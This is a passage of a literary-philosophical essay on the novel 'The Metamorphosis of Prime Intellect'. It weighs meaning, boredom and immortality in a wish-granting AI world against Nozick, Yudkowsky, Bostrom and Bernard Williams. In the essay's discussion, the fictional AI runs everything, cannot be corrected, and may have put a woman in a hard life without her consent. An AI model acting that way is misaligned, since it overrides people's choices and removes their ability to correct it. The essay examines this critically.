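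A study by Hindriks and Douven, also from 2018, comes a little closer. They replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so the choice differs from Nozick's. That difference is relevant to wireheading because it suggests that many people don't mind artificial pleasure as long as they can keep living in the world while they feel it.

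The philosopher David Pearce, who has argued since the 1990s for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, proposes something like this instead of wireheading. He would raise the whole range of human feeling, so that even the worst moments were pleasant but some things still felt better than others. People would keep responding to events and pursuing goals. They would keep having new desires, so they would pass Prime Intellect's test for being human much more easily than AnneMarie does. But to redesign anyone's feelings this way, Prime Intellect would probably have to work out how that person's mind operates, which Lawrence's rule forbids. The rule does let people turn themselves into wireheads one neuron at a time.

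## Whether a life with every wish granted can have meaning

Most people in Cyberspace never become wireheads, but Caroline's criticism of life there applies to them too. On the last day of her life, she tells her daughter that it was boring and, more seriously, that nothing in it mattered. She uses tattoos to explain. Anyone in Cyberspace could wish a tattoo away, and of all the sets she has worn, she cares only about the one she will die with.

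The essays on Williams's website make a similar case, with a good deal more doubt than Caroline has.

### Card counters, spears and un-growth

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams writes that fun and happiness are states, while life is a process. He argues that people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them, and that the pleasure goes once a task can no longer change them. He saw this happen in casinos, where he sat with card counters who could track the cards without thinking. Winning the first million had been an adventure, but winning the second was a grind. They won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour and could barely contain their boredom, because they knew from a spreadsheet that each swing was only a small fluctuation in an upward trend.

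Williams thinks people are restless because restlessness keeps them working to survive and have children. An accomplishment satisfies them for a while and then they want another, so somebody worth a hundred million dollars will risk jail to get a second hundred million. This restlessness suits a short life full of needs, but he sees no reason for it to work over an eternity, or alongside a machine that does everything on request.

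The blackjack example doesn't prove as much as Williams wants, though. He says the game is simple enough to master completely, and the counters presumably kept playing for the money, which nobody in Cyberspace needs. A bored player there can take up the cello, and the essay gives no reason to think that music, mathematics or raising a child can be exhausted the way blackjack can.

In *Technical Background*, Williams bases his argument on work instead, comparing a spear with a hydraulic crane. Even a perfect spear eventually breaks, its maker dies, and the children have to learn the skill again, so spear-making never ends. Modern technology consists of what he calls endgame projects, which people regard as finished and hate having to rebuild. Someone who turns cylinders on a lathe all day may never see the cranes they go into, and may walk through a building without knowing that one of those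 cranes put it up. The wages buy new things, but the joy of having them soon fades. Prime Intellect is the ultimate endgame project, like a crane that puts up every building and never breaks.

The lathe operator's problem comes from the division of labour, and Cyberspace could solve it, because anyone there can make a spear, kill a deer with it and eat the deer. A harder problem is that the hunter knows there would have been food without the hunt.

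Williams also doubts that people could keep growing forever, even if they found enough to do. Minds that take on bigger problems eventually run out of room, and so do populations that keep having children. Decay and death now make that room, so an immortal society would need some other "un-growth". He suggests gradual forgetting or a periodic reset like the one in the film *Vanilla Sky*, though he expects people to dislike any version that works.

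How soon they would need to forget depends mostly on births. Suppose, to invent a generous figure, that each of the fourteen trillion people fills another 10<sup>20</sup> of Prime Intellect's 10<sup>81</sup> bits every year. If nobody has children, the space lasts about 7 × 10<sup>47</sup> years. If each person takes up only 10<sup>20</sup> bits in total, but the population keeps growing by 1.3 percent a year, the space is full in roughly 8,500 years. Making everyone forget 99 percent of everything would then add only about 360 years. Forgetting would therefore do little to help a growing population, while a stable one could put it off more or less indefinitely.

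Williams says he is not a Luddite and doesn't long to join Lawrence and Caroline in their "paradise" after the fall of Prime Intellect. When he wrote the story in 1994, he didn't really agree with its point, which is one reason he never tried very hard to publish it. Still, he calls the point valid and says the book ends with a question he can't answer. In the other essay, he even thinks people need such machines, because their own values don't equip them to sanely handle the power they already have.

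### The last chapter

After Prime Intellect fails, Caroline and Lawrence are young and naked on an Earth with no other people and nothing man-made. They walk to the Ozarks and have children. Life is hard, and one disease or natural disaster could wipe the family out. Lawrence dies after forty-two years, and Caroline dies in a hot spring thirty-one years later. Before her death, Caroline tells her daughter about the computer and makes her promise to burn the birch bark on which Caroline had collected words from the old world.

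The family lives in the Stone Age because Caroline wants it to. She could have taught her children metalworking and steam power, but she has kept even the bow and arrow from them, to put off the day when somebody shoots his brother. She accepts that some of them will die because they have to hunt at close quarters. Lawrence never approved, but he already knew that the alternative didn't work.

The chapter reads most simply as a real return to mortal life. Williams writes that the pair suddenly find another day worth working for because they can't be sure of having it. But he says they are only "apparently" stripped of their immortality, and he offers another reading in the same essay. If they wake up in Cyberspace in an unwritten ninth chapter, then Prime Intellect's real malfunction was that it had been meeting the wrong needs. The Ozarks would be its attempt to keep people happy in the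 long term without relying entirely on what they think they need. He adds that Caroline would be furious, and that Prime Intellect might deal with this through a controlled forgetting. His unfinished sequel starts from this second reading, though he warns that "it won't be quite that simple".

The novel also leans toward the second reading. If Lawrence was right that nothing could bring back the old universe, the Ozarks can't be a restoration. The second reading allows the other fourteen trillion people to still exist somewhere, whereas on the first they have vanished along with the machine that stored them.

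If the second reading is right, Caroline was never in danger in the Ozarks, and believing that she could die was enough to give her a purpose. The Ozarks, despite the hard chores, would then be a kind of experience machine.

On either reading, the ending doesn't show that a life needs death to matter. Caroline resented her restored youth for six centuries, but in the spring she thinks that if she could rise from the water as a young girl again, she would. She now wants more life because her people need her.

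### Yudkowsky's laws of fun

Williams discusses all this under the heading "Fun Theory", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a very long life in a good future worth living. *Fun Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky published much of his work, says that people often use endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending life. The entry replies that a good life has many ingredients, including learning, love and challenge, and that a future built to maximize only one of them will go wrong, with wireheading as its example.

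Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the theory into advice for imagining a world people might want to live in. The list doesn't mention Williams's novel, but Cyberspace breaks many of the laws.

| Yudkowsky's proposal | Cyberspace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People should do interesting things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand. | They ask, and Prime Intellect does it. | Broken |
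| Life should not consist of disconnected episodes without lasting consequences. | Each death game ends with the player restored. | Broken |
| Vastly superior minds should keep off the human playing field. | Prime Intellect runs the whole field. | Broken |
| People should have some real control over their community's politics. | Nobody can change Prime Intellect's rules. | Broken |
| Dangerous options need locks that are hard to open. | Anyone can become a wirehead by naming neurons. | Broken |
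| People should plan their own lives under stable rules that are the same for everyone. | Prime Intellect doesn't plan lives, but it lets Lawrence do things that others can't. | Partly met |
| Pain may exist, but not endless, unendurable pain. | Death Contracts now have time limits. | Mostly met |
| The world should fully engage the senses and the body. | People can have any body and any landscape. | Met |
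| Designers should change surroundings before they change minds. | Lawrence's rule keeps Prime Intellect from interpreting thoughts. | Met |

In another of the laws, Yudkowsky writes that having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who diligently refuses to use it. Caroline has exactly this trouble. She refuses nearly everything, but that doesn't help much because the offer is still open. On her voyage to Lawrence, Prime Intellect won't answer, so she has nothing to refuse. Lawrence built the place to keep visitors away, but it follows several of the laws that Cyberspace breaks, which may be why the voyage absorbs her so completely.

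But this doesn't fully answer Williams. Caroline arrived at the end of the Task with an accusation to make, whereas most of those who had completed it before her solved the puzzle and went home. Yudkowsky concedes that a good future will have few victims left to rescue, and that its people will need something less awful to care about. In a better-run Cyberspace, Caroline would have had no crime to confront, and so would have lacked this reason to complete the Task.

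Yudkowsky and Williams both think that people need challenge and that too much ease can spoil a life. They disagree about whether good design can keep providing challenges. Yudkowsky wants each person's life to keep getting better, and wants people to become smarter, slowly enough to absorb the change. Smarter people get bored faster, but they can also take on problems that used to be beyond them. Williams finds the idea of fulfilment through augmented intelligence "entirely unconvincing" and expects that growth will have to reverse. Who is right depends on whether worthwhile problems run out before minds stop growing, and the example of a few bored men at a blackjack table is too little evidence to settle that.

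Uros Nedic, in *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014), disagrees with the novel and contrasts it with the fiction of Greg Egan, who imagines whole societies that find meaning in existence without death. Nedic complains that Williams's characters become obsessed with pain and death as soon as they lose them, and that the book reduces human drives to basic urges. He calls it a very good book but philosophically simplistic. He has a point about what the story leaves out. Some people in Cyberspace have given up their bodies altogether and must have found something to do for six centuries, but Williams stays with Caroline's circle.

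### The tedium of immortality

Philosophers usually discuss endless boredom through "The Makropulos Case", an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. The essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at the same age for three hundred years. She finds her life unbearably dull, stops taking the elixir and dies.

*The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) sets out the argument as follows. Some desires, such as the desire for water, matter only because you are alive. Others, such as the desire to finish a novel or see your children grow up, give you a reason to stay alive. Bernard Williams calls these categorical desires. Given enough time, you will satisfy or lose interest in each of them. You will then either have nothing left to live for or acquire new desires so unlike your present ones that the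 person who has them might as well be a stranger. Neither prospect gives you a reason now to want to live that long.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, has been answering this since 1994. He grants that some pleasures exhaust themselves, since few people want to climb Everest repeatedly, but he argues that a favourite song stays good if you leave enough time between hearings. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), add that some projects have no end, such as reading every novel, because people keep writing more. Shelly Kagan objects that after billions of great paintings the next one would be new without being fresh. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this can't be true of everything, because it would be absurd to say that after a certain number of close relationships another is worth nothing.

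Pereira and Timmerman report that David Benatar attacks the other half of the dilemma. He argues that a small child would find the desires of the adult she'll become quite alien, yet she plainly has reason to grow up. That seems right, and it leaves Bernard Williams with little argument against a gradual change of character.

His argument doesn't fit Cyberspace very well. Elina took three centuries to get bored, but the death games began within months of the Change, far too soon for anyone to have used up their reasons for living, and Timothy is only 22. So the problem with these lives can't be their length. The guaranteed rescue and the granted wishes are more likely causes, since they were there from the start.

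Aaron Smuts argues that immortals would put everything off, since they would risk nothing by waiting. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that medically immortal people, who are free of disease and ageing, can still die in an accident, so they can't count on another chance. They distinguish this from true immortality, which nothing can end, and they set aside the possibility of a supernatural protector who never fails. In Williams's novel, a computer, Prime Intellect, plays that role. But Smuts's prediction doesn't describe Caroline, who works constantly to keep her rank. Pereira and Timmerman suggest two reasons an immortal might not wait: even somebody who can't die may want to be the first to do something, and most people prefer good things soon.

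Christopher Belshaw proposes that ordinary forgetting would prevent boredom, because nobody tires of *Hamlet* without remembering the earlier performances. Such forgetting is also one of Roger Williams's forms of un-growth, though its purpose there is different. Roy Perrett finds such a life nauseating, since a person who keeps forgetting her progress never gets anywhere. His objection is stronger against Roger Williams than against Belshaw. If a puzzle is worth solving because it changes you, forgetting undoes that change. The spear-maker's children don't have this problem, because they are learning for the first time.

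In Cave and Fischer's *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, Stephen Cave argues against choosing immortality, citing overpopulation and social injustice as well as boredom. The storage figures suggest that overpopulation would become a problem in Cyberspace long before memories filled up.

### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do all day if superintelligent AI went well. Human labour would be obsolete, human nature would be entirely malleable, and no practical purpose would require anyone's effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander explains the title by contrast with "shallow" utopias, which still have scarcity and sickness but handle them better.

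In a fully post-instrumental world, nobody would need to practise even the cello. Hammerton, in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), notes that AI could do better than people at almost anything they might attempt, even their own personal enrichment. Cyberspace does not go this far. Lawrence's rule about minds probably keeps Prime Intellect from installing skills in people, so Caroline still has to practise.

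Some goods stay scarce in any utopia. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which no technology can arrange for everyone who wants it. Caroline's rank is one such good, and it keeps her busy, but rank can't do the same for fourteen trillion people if they all enter one contest. Yudkowsky notes that human ancestors lived in bands of around fifty, where far more people had a chance to be best at something.

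In 2025 John David Pressman, who writes about AI, described a bleaker possibility that he called "existential ennui". He imagines machines that are better company than people and satisfy every human desire at least as well as another human could. Even if the machines were kind, people would have to live with being inferior to them, perhaps alone, since their friends would also prefer the machines. Williams's future is gentler in this respect because people still want one another's attention.

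### Abundance, consent and repair

Abundance isn't the only reason life in Cyberspace can lack meaning. The help available elsewhere didn't spoil Caroline's voyage on Lawrence's planet, because she couldn't call on it there. Other people could presumably set up a hard life in their own spaces and shut out rescue for years at a time. But they couldn't make death permanent, so a hunter there would know she'd be restored if she died, unlike Caroline in the Ozarks.

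Lack of consent explains Caroline's anger better than it explains the general emptiness of life in Cyberspace. Timothy was born there and had nothing taken from him, yet he still spends his time designing ways to die. The last chapter doesn't restore consent either. Caroline's descendants never chose to live without bows or metal, and if Prime Intellect made the Ozarks, it put her there without asking, just as it had put her in Cyberspace.

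The inability to correct the design explains more of what went wrong. Several of the broken laws in the table look repairable. Lawrence could have let people turn down a rescue, for example, and changed the rule back if that didn't help, but the lock-out kept every early mistake in place.

A Cyberspace that people could change would also give them something to do. Deciding how the world should work has lasting consequences, and nobody can settle it with a private wish. The work might eventually end if people agreed that the rules were good enough. They would then be in the same position as the card counters, and Williams's question would apply to them again, though agreement among fourteen trillion people may take a long time.
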